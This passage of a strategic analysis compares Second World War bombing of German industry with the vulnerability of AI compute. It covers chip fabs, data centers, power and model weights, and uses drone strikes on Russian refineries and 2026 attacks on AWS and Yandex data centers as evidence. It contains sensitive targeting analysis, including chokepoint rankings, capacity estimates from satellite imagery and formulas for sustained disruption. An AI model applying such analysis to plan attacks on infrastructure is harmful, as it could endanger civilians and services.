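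The US Strategic Bombing Survey's aircraft specialists had reasoned similarly. They counted some 14,000 fighters among the aircraft that bombing had kept Germany from building, but admitted that Germany might not have been able to use them all. The same objection applies to O'Brien's larger totals. An anti-aircraft gun would have helped at the front only if the army could also supply a crew, ammunition and something to tow it. The guns were also useful where they were, since they shot down bombers and spoiled the aim of others.

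The diversion was still large, and it began well before bombing reduced arms production. It also directly affected existing forces. When the Soviet army destroyed Germany's Army Group Center in the summer of 1944, German troops had little air support, which Harrison and Voth attribute to the bomber offensive.

### Bombing as coercion

Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* examines whether bombing can make a government give in. Pape distinguishes between punishment, which tries to make the population suffer until its leaders yield, and denial, which tries to convince the leaders that their military strategy cannot work. He argues that punishment rarely succeeds. The German case supports his argument, because the government kept fighting until enemy armies had overrun most of the country.

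The Survey found that Germans lost faith in victory and in their leaders under the bombing, and would have voted to leave the war if they could. They kept going to work because a police state left them few alternatives. After the Hamburg raids of 1943, however, Speer warned Hitler that more such attacks could end the war quickly. There is some evidence that Hitler agreed, but the RAF never managed to repeat the shock.

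Newer statistical research suggests that bombing affected behavior more than the Survey believed. Harrison and Voth summarize work on 911 German towns by Maja Adena and colleagues, including Voth. Treason trials revealed resistance activity in 12.1 percent of bombed towns and 1.8 percent of the others, but large cities attracted both bombers and dissidents, so this comparison proves little by itself. The timing of resistance is better evidence. Among bombed towns, the chance that resistance would begin was 17.6 percent in a month with a raid and 7.6 percent in a month without one. Successful fighter pilots also shot down fewer aircraft after bombers hit their hometowns.

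None of this brought the regime near to surrender, so it does not refute Pape, but it suggests that morale affected the war in another way. Nazi leaders remembered the revolution of 1918 and were afraid to push civilians too far, which, according to Harrison and Voth, limited how much the regime could transfer from households to the war effort.

### Was the Survey impartial?

Gian Gentile, a historian and US Army officer, argued in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (2001) that the Survey was less independent than it looked because air force officers had helped frame its questions. As a result, it focused on which targets had worked best and gave less thought to whether bombing an economy was the right approach. Gentile did not accuse the Survey of faking its results.

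The Survey's origins give this some support. Meilinger traces the idea for the Survey to Muir Fairchild, who had taught the industrial web theory before the war. General Arnold, who recruited the chairman, wanted a report that could guide the postwar organization of the air forces, which hoped to become an independent service. But Arnold told the chairman to report directly to the Secretary of War and the President, not to Arnold.

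Some of the Survey's conclusions were convenient for the American air force. Its emphasis on basic industries resembles Fairchild's lectures, and it rated American precision attacks above British area raids. The historian Thomas Hughes complained that the Survey mixed the results of bombers and fighters in attacks on transport, and so credited strategic bombing with work done by tactical aircraft. The Survey's later report on Japan is the clearest example of a conclusion that came before the evidence. It said that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs or an invasion. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces that claim to a bombing plan that Paul Nitze, one of the Survey's directors, had promoted before the Japanese surrender.

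The European reports document the poor accuracy of American bombing and the failure of the Schweinfurt raids, in which the Americans lost many bombers, so they are not simply advocacy for the air force. The British unit, which had different loyalties, also concluded that area bombing had done little to reduce arms output and that the attack on transport had been effective. Gentile's criticism therefore casts more doubt on the word "decisive" than on the production figures.

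### What the campaign cost

The Survey counted 79,265 American and 79,281 British airmen lost in Europe, along with about 40,000 aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine treats all these men as dead, but the Survey described them only as "lost in air action", which probably includes many who became prisoners. The Eighth Air Force alone had 26,000 dead, more than the entire US Marine Corps had in the war.

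The Survey estimated that bombing in Germany killed at least 305,000 people, wounded 780,000, left 7.5 million homeless, and destroyed or badly damaged a fifth of all dwellings. The German records behind these estimates included foreigners as well as Germans, so the dead probably included some of the forced laborers whom the Allies were fighting to free. More than 85 percent of the American bombs that hit Germany fell after the invasion of France.

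The cost to the attackers depends on what is included. The United States spent $9.2 billion on heavy bombers, or 5 percent of its spending on armaments. That figure includes bombers sent to the Pacific but excludes escort fighters, bombs, fuel, airfields and crews. Aircraft and air forces together took 35 percent of American war production and 40 to 50 percent of Britain's. Germany devoted 40 percent of its output to its air force, so the air war was a heavy burden on both sides, though the Allies could afford it more easily.

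The RAF also lost far fewer aircraft per ton of bombs dropped as German defenses weakened. During most of 1941 and 1942 it dropped barely 50 tons for each aircraft it lost, but in the autumn of 1944 it dropped almost 500. Meilinger concludes that the offensive was worthwhile because it shortened the war and saved tens of thousands of Allied lives. He may be right, but he doesn't estimate how long the war would have lasted if Britain and the United States had spent the same resources on something else.

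### Where the accounts agree

Historians disagree about the value of the campaign but mostly agree on the sequence of events. Bombing slowed the growth of German arms production in 1943 without reversing it. Output began to fall only in the second half of 1944, after the Allies had won control of the air and could hit the same fuel plants and railways repeatedly. Before then, bombing weakened the German armed forces mainly by wearing down the fighter force and tying up guns and workers in air defense.

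The accounts also leave little doubt that bombing industry took a long time to affect the army. Fuel was the main exception. Steel was more typical. The Survey did not consider the steel shortage decisive, and some German industries still had generous stocks when the war ended.

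## Which parts of the AI compute supply resemble the wartime targets

A data center depends on many suppliers, and damage would affect each differently. The plants that make AI chips resemble the bearing works at Schweinfurt, because a few firms make most of the supply and could not rebuild a lost plant quickly. Electricity is closer to the German power and oil systems, and the buildings that house the chips have something in common with airframe plants. All these comparisons are imperfect, because a chip keeps working for years after it leaves the factory, and destroying the chips does not necessarily destroy the models that ran on them.

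### Chip plants and ball bearings

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data. Factories known as fabs make both on silicon wafers, and a packaging plant joins them into one unit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

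The prewar American planners were looking for this kind of concentration. A fab would also be much harder to restore than the bearing industry was. After the Schweinfurt raids, German firms replaced damaged machine tools from ample reserves, and Messerschmitt's workers restarted production under a tarpaulin. A fab could not recover in either way, because its most advanced machines come from a single maker and it needs clean rooms, since one speck of dust can ruin a chip. According to CNAS, building a new fab takes two to four years, and sometimes longer.

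The industry also has little slack, whereas much of wartime German industry worked a single shift. Since late 2025 TSMC has run its three-nanometer lines, which make the newest AI chips, close to planned capacity and sometimes above it, partly by postponing maintenance. Customers have booked its next generation of capacity through 2028. The head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030. Advanced packaging was the tightest step in 2023 and has eased since, but a shortage of it reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million.

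Olson would have asked which uses of these wafers a country could give up. There are many, since smartphones and other products have historically used far more of the advanced wafer capacity than AI has. AI companies expanded by outbidding the makers of those products, and a government could go further and reserve wafers for defense. But shifting capacity this way takes time and works only while some plants survive. In 2021, chipmakers had already promised their capacity to other customers, so carmakers left vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars unfinished because they lacked chips costing a few dollars. The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion.

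Schweinfurt's bearings went mainly to the German war effort, whereas TSMC makes chips for American companies and much of the rest of the world. An attack on TSMC's fabs would be an attack on Taiwan, and it would cut off chips to many countries besides the intended victim, possibly including the attacker.

### Chips already installed

The planners of 1943 wrongly assumed that Germany had almost no stock of bearings. The same mistake would be hard to make about AI chips, because the stock is known to be large. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2023.

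The formula for bearings divided the stock by the gap between use and production. It does not fit chips, because running a model does not use a chip up. If all production stopped, the installed stock would shrink only as chips failed or their owners retired them:

**K = K₀ × (1 − w)ᵗ**

If 10 percent of the remaining computing capacity goes out of service each year, an illustrative figure, 81 percent of the starting capacity is left after two years and 66 percent after four. At 20 percent a year, 64 percent is left after two years and 41 percent after four. In either case, a company could probably rebuild a lost fab before half of the existing capacity had gone.

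Owners have good reason to keep old chips running. CNAS cites data showing that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier, even though newer chips are much faster. Meta said it would extend the planned life of some older data centers because it could not buy new servers fast enough.

Losing the fabs would stop growth in AI computing capacity. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The loss would quickly slow what a state builds next, but would take years to weaken any system its forces already run.

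Some installed chips could also serve as a reserve in an emergency. Epoch AI notes that the top AI companies do not use much of the world's AI compute, so a company that lost its own chips might rent others, or its government might requisition them. Germany gave its bearing commissioner similar powers in 1943. A government today would need to deal with only a few owners, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. AI companies already ration compute. Anthropic, for example, has tightened usage limits on its Claude models at peak hours. In a war, customers with less urgent needs would presumably lose access first.

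### Data halls and airframe plants

An attack on data centers would destroy some of the chips already installed, which an attack on fabs would leave untouched. But installed chips are spread over many more places than chip manufacturing is. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that some 60 of the largest sites together represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of deployed AI compute. The count includes sites still under construction, so the share is approximate.

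The largest single site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has a capacity of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, judging by a comparison in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). That is about 2.5 percent of the world total on Liang's figures. The table compares these shares with some wartime ones.

| Supply | Share | Held by |
|---|---|---|
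| German ball bearings, 1943 | About half | One town |
| German trucks, 1944 | Most | Three plants |
| German generating capacity | Almost 40% | 45 power stations |
| World's most advanced chips, 2026 | About 90% | One company |
| World AI compute, by owner, end of 2025 | 71% | Five companies |
| World AI compute, by site, mid-2026 | 27% | About 60 sites |

The company rows overstate how much one attack could destroy, because each company has several sites. TSMC, for example, already makes advanced chips in Arizona as well as Taiwan. When measured by location, compute looks more like the German power system than the bearing industry.

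In some ways data halls resemble airframe plants. German firms built aircraft to shared patterns and could supply each other with parts. Data centers in different places similarly run the same chip models, and software can often move from one center to another with modest changes. Builders can also put up a hall's outer shell fairly quickly.

The electronics in a data center are more fragile than the machine tools in a wartime factory, which often survived when a roof fell on them. Heat, smoke and water can ruin a server that falling debris never touches, and an owner may not trust the servers that still switch on. The loss would also be expensive, because computing equipment makes up the large majority of the cost of building an AI data center, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

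Replacing the chips might still be quick if the fabs were working. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom alone would take a little over seven weeks to ship as much capacity as Colossus 2 contains. The owner of a destroyed site would need somewhere to install the chips, and because they already have a buyer, it would get them early only if a government gave it priority or it paid a very high price.

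German aircraft firms moved into textile mills and car barns, but AI chips cannot run in an ordinary warehouse. Cottier and Bye note that modern AI servers draw more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in northern China, has three zones of almost identical buildings. One zone has far less cooling equipment than the others, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. Even many existing data centers would therefore need new cooling and electrical equipment before they could take chips from a damaged site.

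### Power, cooling and networks

The Survey thought the Allies had been wrong not to target electricity, partly because nobody could stockpile it. Data centers can't store much of it either. Their batteries and backup generators are meant for short interruptions, and the generators need regular fuel deliveries.

Power equipment is also slow to replace. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in recent years buyers have commonly waited two years or more for them. In peacetime, getting electricity to a new site has been slow enough to dominate the economics of AI data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Their figures describe new projects waiting for permits and grid connections. After an attack, a government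 could waive much of the paperwork, but manufacturers would still need time to build replacement transformers.

Power stations most closely resemble the synthetic oil plants, which were also large, fixed in place and essential to many users. But only 13 plants made most of Germany's aviation gasoline, while a large country has hundreds of power stations joined by a grid. A grid is not a complete safeguard, as Germany's experience showed, but data centers use only a modest part of a large country's electricity. Officials could keep the important ones running by cutting off other customers, which would shift the burden to civilians. Germany similarly kept its explosives plants supplied for a time by taking nitrogen from farms.

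A power failure would do less lasting harm than a fire, since it normally leaves the chips intact. Companies save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can resume from the last copy when the power returns. To keep a data center idle by cutting its power, an attacker would have to keep attacking during repairs, as the Allies did at Leuna.

Cooling is similar, because chips slow down or shut down when they overheat and work again afterward if undamaged. Pumps and chillers are common industrial equipment with several makers, so they are probably easier to replace than chips.

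Inside a data center, very fast network links let thousands of chips work on one model. The switches that control these links contain chips made from the same kind of wafers as AI chips, so the two compete for the same scarce capacity. Between data centers, fiber-optic cables carry data much as railways carried goods for German industry. But each cable serves many customers, data can take many possible routes, and a finished model is far easier to move than a trainload of coal.

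### What a strike would leave intact

Copies of a model's weights can survive the destruction of any one data center. Many models' weights are already public and can be downloaded by anyone, though developers of closed models keep theirs private and sell access.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models. He took the best open-weight model's score on a common index of test results and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026.

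A state that lost its best closed model could therefore switch to an open-weight model that matched the best public models of three or four months earlier. The true gap may be wider because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap would also widen if new open-weight models stopped appearing. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind 29 days later, simply because time had passed. If an attack on China stopped Moonshot and similar companies from training new models, the world would lose its best source of open weights.

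Weights are also of little use without chips to run them. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after three days because demand for its earlier Kimi K3 model overwhelmed its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that publishing the weights allowed other organizations to run K3 on their own hardware. Publishing weights would also let a model outlast the loss of its developer's data centers, provided that somebody else had enough chips and was willing to use them to run it.

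AI methods would also survive an attack on compute. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, contrasts compute, which is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain, with algorithms and know-how, which spread easily. Little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that performed about as well. Egan also cites research showing that improved methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that lost half its training compute could, after eight months and without new chips, train a model as capable as the best it could have trained before the loss. It would still be behind rivals that had the same methods and all their chips. It might also fail to sustain that rate of improvement, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead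 to better methods.

The people who build models mostly work in offices away from the data centers, so they would usually survive an attack on the hardware. In the air war of 1944, by contrast, Germany could replace its fighter planes but not its experienced pilots. An AI program would lose equipment, which is easier to replace than expertise as long as someone is still making it.

### The American and Chinese positions

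Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. Dan Wang uses the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain.

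China would also take longer to make up a loss. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. American export controls have kept Huawei from the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Its biggest problem in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply, although Epoch AI expects that gap to narrow to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

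Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger campus, probably one of China's three largest AI sites, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, or 7 percent of Colossus 2. Broadcom ships that much in less than four days. The site accounted for about 11 percent of all the chips of Huawei's main type that the company had sold by the end of March. To make the estimate, Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the buildings in satellite images and calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the space.

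The estimate has a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Analysts can see a data center's cooling equipment but not its chips, so an attacker might know its target's computing power only to within a factor of four. Allied analysts had a similar problem at Schweinfurt in 1943, when they could see the wrecked roofs but not the machines still working underneath.

China also rents chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented supply at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, twelve times Horinger's capacity, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Strikes on Chinese territory would not reach these chips, just as the Allies could not bomb the Swedish plants that sold bearings to Germany. But the supply depends on the chips' foreign owners and on American tolerance. Parekh (2026), in *AI*,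 reports that in November Washington and American AI companies moved to block foreign rentals, chip smuggling and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese models.

China's advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help narrow the gap with the United States. Plentiful power would help China reconnect surviving chips after an attack, but it would not replace destroyed ones. The United States has far more chips and much better access to new ones, but most of its new chips come from factories in Taiwan. A war over Taiwan could cut off that supply, while China's smaller domestic production might continue.

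### Is compute like oil?

IAPS argues that compute is a strategic resource, as oil was, because it is scarce, useful to both armies and economies, concentrated in a few countries and possible to control. It compares US restrictions on chip exports with the US oil embargo against Japan in 1941. Egan similarly calls compute the "fuel of the AI revolution". The comparison is sound as a description of why governments compete for chips. Chip production is even more concentrated than oil production was, and export controls have held China back.

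The comparison with oil is a poor guide to how quickly a loss of chips would take effect. The German air force burned fuel every day, so it began grounding aircraft about three months after the first attacks on the synthetic fuel plants. A country that received no more chips would lose no computing power at first and would still have most of it two years later. Chips are closer to machine tools, which also last for years and can be switched from one product to another. IAPS itself makes a better comparison when it likens compute to steel production capacity, meaning the mills rather than the steel.

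Computing time resembles electricity in that nobody can save an idle hour of it for later. If an attack shut a data center for a month, its owner would lose a month of training or inference, even if every chip survived. The effect on the armed forces would depend on how much of their work needs a distant data center and whether other chips could take over that work. The German army had much less choice when it ran short of fuel, because it could not shift a tank's work to another vehicle's engine as a data center's users might be able to shift theirs to other chips.

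## Attacks on refineries and data centers with drones and missiles

Most bombs that American crews aimed at German factories missed, but a modern long-range drone or missile can hit a chosen building. If poor accuracy was the main reason bombing took so long to weaken the German army, attacks with these weapons should work faster. Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil refineries is a large recent test of this. Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers in 2026, and those attacks provide some evidence of how computing recovers from physical damage in wartime.

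### Accurate weapons with small warheads

Ukraine's long-range drones carry far less explosive than a ballistic missile. IntelliNews' *How effective are Ukraine’s drone strikes at destroying Russian refinery production?* quotes an analyst on the "big difference" between hitting a refinery six times with 50 kilograms of explosive and hitting it once with 300. The first raid on Leuna dropped on the order of a thousand times as much inside the plant as one small drone carries, yet the plant was partly running again in about ten days. A single drone will usually cause repairable damage unless it starts a large fire.

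Drones make it much easier to attack the same target repeatedly. Heavy losses of bombers and crews kept the Americans away from Schweinfurt for four months. A drone has no crew, and the attacker expects to lose it even if the attack succeeds. The number of attacks therefore depends mainly on how many drones the attacker can build and how many get past the defenses. A country with a steady supply of drones is less likely to pause its attacks for that long.

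### How Russia absorbed the attacks of 2025

Ukraine attacked Russian energy facilities 120 times in 2025, including 81 attacks on refineries, according to Bloomberg figures reported by The Moscow Times (2026). Most of the other attacks hit ports and offshore oil and gas installations.

The attacks of early August stopped all or part of production at two of the largest refineries owned by Rosneft, the state oil company. One lost about half its fuel output because drones had damaged two of its three main refining units. The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Refinery Capacity Drops Nearly 10% After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025) gives an expected repair time of about a month for both plants. In the meantime, Russia exported more crude oil through its western ports, losing the extra income from refining but still selling the oil. Germany could not do this in 1944 because it was short of crude oil.

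Between August and October, Ukrainian attacks disabled 20 percent of Russia's refining capacity, yet output fell by only 3 to 6 percent. Industry sources told Reuters that other plants had started up idle units, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Strikes Take 20% of Russia’s Oil Refining Offline*. A short formula shows how much protection idle capacity gives:

**L = (u − (1 − d)) / u**

L is the share of output lost, u is the share of capacity in use before the attacks, and d is the share of capacity the attacks disable. If L is negative, the surviving plants can make up the whole loss. Russia could refine about 6.6 million barrels a day and, a year earlier, had been refining about 5.4 million, so u was 82 percent. The table applies the formula to several levels of damage, assuming the surviving plants run at full capacity.

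| Capacity disabled | Capacity left, million barrels a day | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 | None |
| 20% | 5.3 | 2% |
| 25% | 5.0 | 8% |
| 38% | 4.1 | 24% |
| 45% | 3.6 | 33% |

Russia's actual output in the autumn of 2025 was about 5.1 million barrels a day, close to the limit of what the remaining 80 percent of capacity could process. The formula treats refineries as interchangeable, but an idle unit may be far from customers or make the wrong mix of fuels, so we would expect somewhat larger losses than it predicts. By that autumn Russia had used up nearly all its spare capacity, so any further damage would reduce output almost barrel for barrel.

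Some reports at the time put the damage much higher. Vakulenko (2025), in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia's Oil Refining Capacity?*, called the damage serious but probably not critical. Output fell by 6 percent at most, which supports his skepticism, because losing 38 percent of capacity for any length of time would have cut output by about a quarter.

The number of attacks and the time needed for repairs together determine how much capacity is out of use on an average day:

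**d = (a × r × h) / N**

Here a is the number of attacks a month, r is the repair time in months, h is the share of a plant that each attack shuts down, and N is the number of plants. The 81 attacks in 2025 average 6.75 a month. If each one shut down half of one of Russia's 30 major refineries for a month, as in the August example, an average of 11 percent of capacity would have been out of use. That is less than the 18 percent that stood idle before the attacks, which helps explain why Russian oil processing fell by only about 3 percent that year. The formula assumes the plants are equal in size and no attack hits a plant already under repair, and it counts every attack as a success, so it probably overstates the damage.

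Most of the losses from the attacks were indirect. Yevgeny Borovikov of the insurance broker Mains estimated the direct damage to the oil and gas industry at more than 100 billion rubles ($1.29 billion). Lost profits and other indirect losses brought the total above 1 trillion rubles.

### More attacks and slower repairs in 2026

Ukraine stepped up its attacks from late March 2026. In May, nearly all the major refineries in central Russia stopped or reduced fuel production. These plants had about a quarter of the country's refining capacity and made more than 30 percent of its gasoline and about 25 percent of its diesel, according to Reuters figures in thepublic.info's *Ukrainian drones have brought most oil refineries in central Russia*. The Moscow Times (2026) reported on May 20 that other refineries that might have covered the loss, as they had in 2025, were also under attack and could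 not run at full capacity.

Russian output of petroleum products and coke was 13.5 percent lower in May than a year earlier, according to IntelliNews' *COMMENT: Ukraine's refinery campaign is turning oil into Russia's weakest economic link*. The formula gives a fall of about 8 percent if a quarter of capacity is out of use. Damage to plants outside central Russia probably accounts for much of the difference. Construction work to expand a large refinery in Tatarstan, rather than drones, caused some of the decline.

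By July the damage was greater, though accounts differ on how much. IntelliNews says the Financial Times put the fall in refinery throughput at 45 percent. Pitsuriak's summary for the Ukrainian news site Babel, *Russia is experiencing the biggest fuel crisis*, reports the newspaper's finding as more than 30 percent of "actual" capacity and 45 percent of "nominal" capacity. The two figures are consistent if "actual" means the capacity Russia had been using, because disabling 45 percent of all capacity would reduce output by 33 percent (last row of the table). The fall in output was therefore probably closer to a third than to 45 percent.

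The second formula shows how the damage could grow so quickly. If Ukraine had doubled its 2025 rate of attack and repairs had taken two months instead of one, the share of capacity out of use would have risen from 11 to 45 percent. The exact match with the July estimate is a coincidence, but the reports do describe more frequent attacks and slower repairs.

More drones were getting through, and repairs were taking longer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained in June that earlier attacks had mostly damaged first-stage refining units, which are fairly easy to repair. The newer attacks had also damaged more complex equipment, and Russia had to import some replacement parts. Even refineries that kept up their volume sometimes had to sell lower-standard fuel. Repairs at Leuna had also slowed once the damage reached complex equipment.

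Repair times varied widely. IntelliNews' *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart* reports that drones had hit all 30 major refineries but that the plants could repair much of the damage fairly quickly. One refinery faced about two weeks offline. The Financial Times used satellite images, plant layouts and heat readings, and found that damage at some large plants lasted weeks or months, while others had not fully recovered after a year. Repair times could vary this much if most strikes break something simple and a few break something that Russia cannot make.

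Accuracy clearly saved effort. Ukraine had neither heavy bombers nor control of the air, both of which the Allies needed in 1944, yet it reduced the output of refineries spread across a very large country. It still had to eliminate Russia's spare refining capacity before fuel production fell much, and then keep attacking to stop the plants from recovering.

### Fuel for drivers and fuel for the front

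Russian drivers felt the campaign well before it clearly affected the army. The government banned gasoline exports from April to the end of July 2026 to protect domestic supply. Babel's summary calls the fuel crisis the country's worst since the collapse of the Soviet Union. IntelliNews later found that shortages and lines at filling stations were easing because Russia was importing more fuel from Belarus and Kazakhstan. Those suppliers played a role similar to that of the Swedish and Swiss bearing makers in 1943, since Ukraine could not attack their refineries as it attacked Russia's.

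The effect on the front is much less certain. Reports through the summer of 2026 describe civilian shortages, lost exports and damage to the federal budget, but they do not establish that Russian units had to stop operations for lack of fuel. Olson would have expected exports and private driving to suffer first, because they are the uses of fuel that a government at war can most easily give up.

Russia and Germany differ partly in how much output they lost. Germany lost nearly all its output of aviation gasoline in 1944 and had hardly any civilian use of it left to cut. Russia in July 2026 was probably still refining about two-thirds of its former volume. If the armed forces needed, for example, a tenth of normal output, the government could in principle supply them in full until output had fallen by 90 percent. Shortages of a particular fuel or trouble moving fuel to the front could cause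 problems sooner.

The campaign could still weaken Russian forces indirectly. A government that earns less from oil has less to spend on weapons and soldiers' pay. Refineries across the country also need protection, which ties up air-defense weapons that could otherwise protect troops. Germany's anti-aircraft guns were a heavy burden in the Second World War for the same reason. These losses are harder to observe than tanks running out of fuel.

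### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing and storage to customers. Another strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. The explosions damaged the buildings and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage.

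Six months later, in September, AWS said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites, according to Connor Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. AWS promised to replace the damaged equipment.

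*Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, an explainer by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, reports that AWS had permanently lost customer data in one Emirati availability zone and in every zone in Bahrain. AWS was still trying to recover data in the other two Emirati zones. An availability zone is a data center or group of data centers that a cloud company runs separately from the others in a region so that one failure does not stop them all. Customers usually spread data over several zones to protect it against the failure of one building, but a customer with copies in two Bahraini zones could have lost both.

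The attack led insurers to raise the price of war coverage in the Gulf and the Emirates to reconsider their plans for a very large AI campus. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. Martin points out that neither AWS nor its competitors in the region can promise customers safety from another attack.

### Russian and Ukrainian strikes

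Russia was attacking Ukrainian data centers by September 2026 and, according to a Meduza headline of September 28, called this a "mandatory digital detox". Martin describes Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers the following month as retaliation. Russia had attacked even though its own data centers were within range of Ukrainian drones. This is slight evidence against the idea that countries will spare each other's computing for fear of reprisal, though the two were already fighting a full-scale war and neither was threatening the other with an AI breakthrough.

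Ukraine's main target was Yandex, a Russian internet company that runs a search engine, email, maps, taxis, deliveries and a large cloud business. Drones hit its data centers at Sasovo on October 8, at Kaluga on October 9 and near Vladimir on October 11. In the week of October 16, Ukraine also struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Striking an unfinished site is an attack on future capacity, because the site has few or no customer files or running services to lose. The Russian news agency FederalPress (2026) reported that attacks on Russian data centers continued into November.

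### How Yandex ran out of spare capacity

The attacks shut down all of the Sasovo and Vladimir sites and part of the Kaluga site. Russians could not call taxis, make some payments, order deliveries or read their email. Banks, shops and news sites that rented space from Yandex also failed. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) found disruptions in at least six countries. In Russia, two government systems, one for veterinary inspection and one for pesticide tracking, went into emergency mode, although the agency responsible for them blamed a power failure in the Vladimir region.

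Yandex prepared for the loss of a site by regularly practicing shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the work to the other five, according to a BBC News Russian report cited by Meduza. The company had not designed the data centers to withstand drones. On October 11, it updated its user agreement to class drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control and disclaim liability for the results.

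The refinery formula also applies here. Suppose the six sites were equal in size and any five could just carry the full load. Then u was five-sixths, or 83 percent, almost the same as for Russian refineries. Losing two sites and half of another, which is roughly what happened, would leave 3.5 sites to do the work of five, a shortage of 30 percent. These numbers are illustrative because the sites differ in size and Yandex has not published how much capacity it lost.

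Yandex lost the three sites within four days, long before it could replace anything, so it had to cope with all the losses at once. The Allies had rarely inflicted losses on a German industry faster than it could replace them. Yandex's cloud business went into emergency mode after the attack on October 11. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst quoted by Meduza, took this to mean that the company had no spare capacity left.

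Like German firms before it, Yandex then turned to other producers. It told customers to copy their data and rent servers from its competitors Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, and agreed with them on a faster way to transfer customers. By October 14, critical services were running at backup sites while the damaged equipment was still out of use, according to the Russian technology site SecurityLab (2026). The digital ministry was also preparing reserve capacity. Yandex's cloud had about 64,000 customers, so taking in even some of them was a considerable task for smaller companies.

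New equipment was harder to find than rented space. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months. Other companies doubted that anyone could buy large numbers of servers before the end of the year and expected prices to rise. Some Russian data centers began buying anti-drone equipment, so the attacks imposed costs on companies that Ukraine had not hit.

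### Recovery of services, data and computing capacity

Yandex's announcements over the following weeks mostly concern services and stored files, so they can give the impression that it had recovered almost completely by December. A service has recovered when people can use it again, wherever it runs, and data has recovered when its owner can read it. Computing capacity has recovered only when an equivalent number of chips is running again, and a company can restore most of its services well before that by using spare machines or renting someone else's.

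Services recovered first. According to the business newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Yandex had restored the key functions of every service by October 29, 18 days after the last of the three attacks. Engineers were still restoring less important functions in November.

Restoring access to stored files took longer. On October 28, users could reach about 96 percent of the data on Yandex Disk, the company's file-storage service, according to Infox.ru's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 96% данных на "Диске"* (2026). Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026) reported 99.55 percent by November 19. The inaccessible share had fallen from about 4 percent to 0.45 percent, or by about half each week on average.

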